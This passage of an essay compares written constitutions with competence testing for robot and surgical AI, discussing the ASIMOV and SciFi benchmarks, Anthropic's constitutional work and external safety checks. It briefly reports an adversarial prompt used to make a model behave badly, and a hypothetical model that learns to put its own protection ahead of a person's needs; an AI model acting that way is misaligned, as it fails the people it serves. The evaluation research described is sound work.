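A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how well such principles work. They used language and image models to turn hospital injury reports and real pictures of places where a robot might work into situations where something could go wrong. The model being tested labels an action as desirable or not, and its score is how often its labels match people's.

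They also had a language model write the constitutions. It drafted rules from the same kinds of material, then amended them to deal with cases that the first wording handled badly. The York group added exceptions to its curtain rule in a similar way, but lawyers, carers and users did the work. Using a model is much faster, and it can process thousands of situations, but none of the people who will live with the robot has had a say in the rules.

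The best generated constitution reached 84.3% agreement, higher than with no constitution or a human-written one. Sermanet and colleagues also compared constitutions of different lengths to study the trade-off between general and specific rules. General rules apply to more situations but leave a model more freedom to interpret them, while specific rules give clearer guidance in fewer cases. Specificity alone may not explain the generated constitution's advantage, because its rules had also been through rounds of amendment, unlike Asimov's laws.

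In *SciFi-Benchmark*, some of the same researchers generated constitutions from the decisions of robots and computers in 824 works of science fiction and science writing. These constitutions were also among the best performers on the hospital-based benchmark, which makes it less likely that rules generated from the same sort of material as the test did well only because of that match. On the fictional dilemmas, a constitution raised agreement with people from 79.4% to 95.8%. With an added prompt meant to make the model behave badly, agreement was 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one.

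In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues present a successor to the ASIMOV benchmark that is closer to what a robot has to do. They turned injury reports into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, and the model has to detect the danger and recognise when to intervene. They also trained models to reason about a particular robot's limits, such as how much it can lift, which its designers state in the instructions. A weight limit is a task-level rule, but its enforcement depends on the model, which has to estimate a box's weight from a picture and then keep to the limit.

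### Specific and general principles in language models

Developers of language models had already compared specific rules with general principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a method in which one model judges another's answers against a written list of principles, and the model that gave the answers learns from those judgements. To test whether a long list was necessary, they tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

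The largest models in the study generalised from the broad principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in gaining power, although the principle did not mention power. More detailed lists of principles still gave the developers finer control over particular kinds of harm. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle are useful.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, in which it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules. The company acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But it objects that they don't cover every situation and can do damage when a model follows them rigidly. It is also concerned that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn a broader lesson than intended. For example, a model trained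 always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn to put its own protection ahead of the person's needs.

Anthropic nonetheless keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It considers firm rules most appropriate when mistakes are so serious that predictability becomes essential, or when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough. Both conditions hold for a learned policy that controls a cautery hook. Anthropic's reasons for preferring judgement in conversation therefore largely support firm rules in surgery.

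### Why agreement in text is not safe movement

In the text experiments, the harmful thing is usually an instruction or an answer, which the model can reject. Surgical injuries seldom start with a harmful instruction. For example, a robot may be told to cut the cystic duct, which any constitution would permit, and cut the common bile duct by mistake. A model that judges only the instruction would not catch this error.

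A written scenario also states the relevant facts. If it mentions a hot cup of coffee and a small child, the model only has to connect them. A robot first has to work out that the cup is hot and that the shape behind the chair is a child. Images and videos test part of this ability, but a generated video shows a danger that somebody chose to include, and it doesn't change in response to the robot's actions.

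A robot's output also differs from a language model's. A language model that chooses between "desirable" and "undesirable" gives one answer, and people can count how often they agree with it. A robot produces positions and forces several times a second or more, and a movement that is safe 2 mm from a vessel may be disastrous at 0.5 mm. A constitution covers that difference only if someone has measured it and written it down.

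Finally, a model may lose its language ability when it is trained to move. The π0.5 model began with a language model that could handle longer instructions, but it did worse with them after its surgical training. Neither Su and colleagues' policy nor the winning design in the rabbit experiment received a constitution. To show that principles make a robot's movements safer, researchers would have to run the same robot on the same physical tasks with and without them, and count injuries to tissue or damage to the surroundings instead of agreements with a panel.

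### Judging competence

If nobody can find the rules inside a learned policy, regulators could assess the policy by what it does. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the National Law Review's summary, the paper considers assessing the competence of these devices much as clinicians are assessed. The FDA requested public comments on the paper, which sets no requirements. The paper is not specifically about robots, but the question of how to assess competence would also apply to a surgical robot controlled by a vision-language-action model.

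Medicine assesses surgeons' knowledge and performance without examining the rules in their heads. Trainees pass written and practical examinations, operate under supervision and gradually take on harder cases. Hospitals then decide which procedures each surgeon may perform, and review the results. A robot could progress similarly, from artificial tissue to animal organs, live animals and then patients under close supervision, with permission for one procedure at a time.

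Such an assessment would cover abilities that are hard to put into rules. Kim and colleagues' robot adapted to eight gallbladders of different shapes and recovered from its own mistakes about six times on each. Checking a robot against a list of forbidden movements would not show whether it could do either. Robots would also be easier to assess than surgeons in one respect, because surgeons differ from one another, while identical copies of a policy should behave the same way under the same conditions. Results from a hundred hospitals could therefore count as evidence about a single policy.

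The main argument against relying on competence alone is that an examination tests only a small sample of what a person will have to do. Examinations work for surgeons partly because people who can do the sampled tasks can usually do similar ones. The same isn't reliably true of learned policies. The software in the rabbit experiment lost track of the phase of the operation when given pictures from another endoscope, and π0.5 did worse when "lift" replaced "pick up". An examiner would not think to test whether a qualified surgeon could cope with either change.

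Rare injuries are also hard to test for. Surgeons cause major bile duct injuries in about 3 per 1,000 operations. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate is no higher, testers would need roughly 1,000 operations without such an injury. No trainee performs that many before qualifying, but examiners have other grounds for confidence. They can ask why the trainee chose a particular place to cut, and they expect a trainee who is unsure to stop and ask for help.

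A robot that asks for help also needs a safe way to hand over control. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers behind the gallbladder experiment, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could stop it and take over at any time. None of the eight operations required a takeover, so the experiment did not test one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* lists the safe transfer of control mid-task as an unsolved problem.

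Retraining a policy would also invalidate some of the evidence gathered on the old version, because the new one may behave differently anywhere, including in situations where the old one did well. The manufacturer can easily repeat a fixed set of tests in simulation, but not a thousand operations. A separate check on the cautery current keeps working when the policy changes, as long as the instruments and sensors stay the same. This is a strong reason to keep such checks even for a policy that has passed every test.

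Checking rules can miss errors, since a robot can satisfy all five conditions for the cautery current while holding the wrong tissue. Only a test of the whole operation would show how often that happens. The test should include the outer layer, because AEGIS changed where the robot went and therefore which situations the policy had to handle. It should also record every intervention by the outer layer. If the layer blocks a dangerous command in 1 operation out of 20, a hundred operations will produce about five such events for engineers to study, probably long before any patient is hurt.
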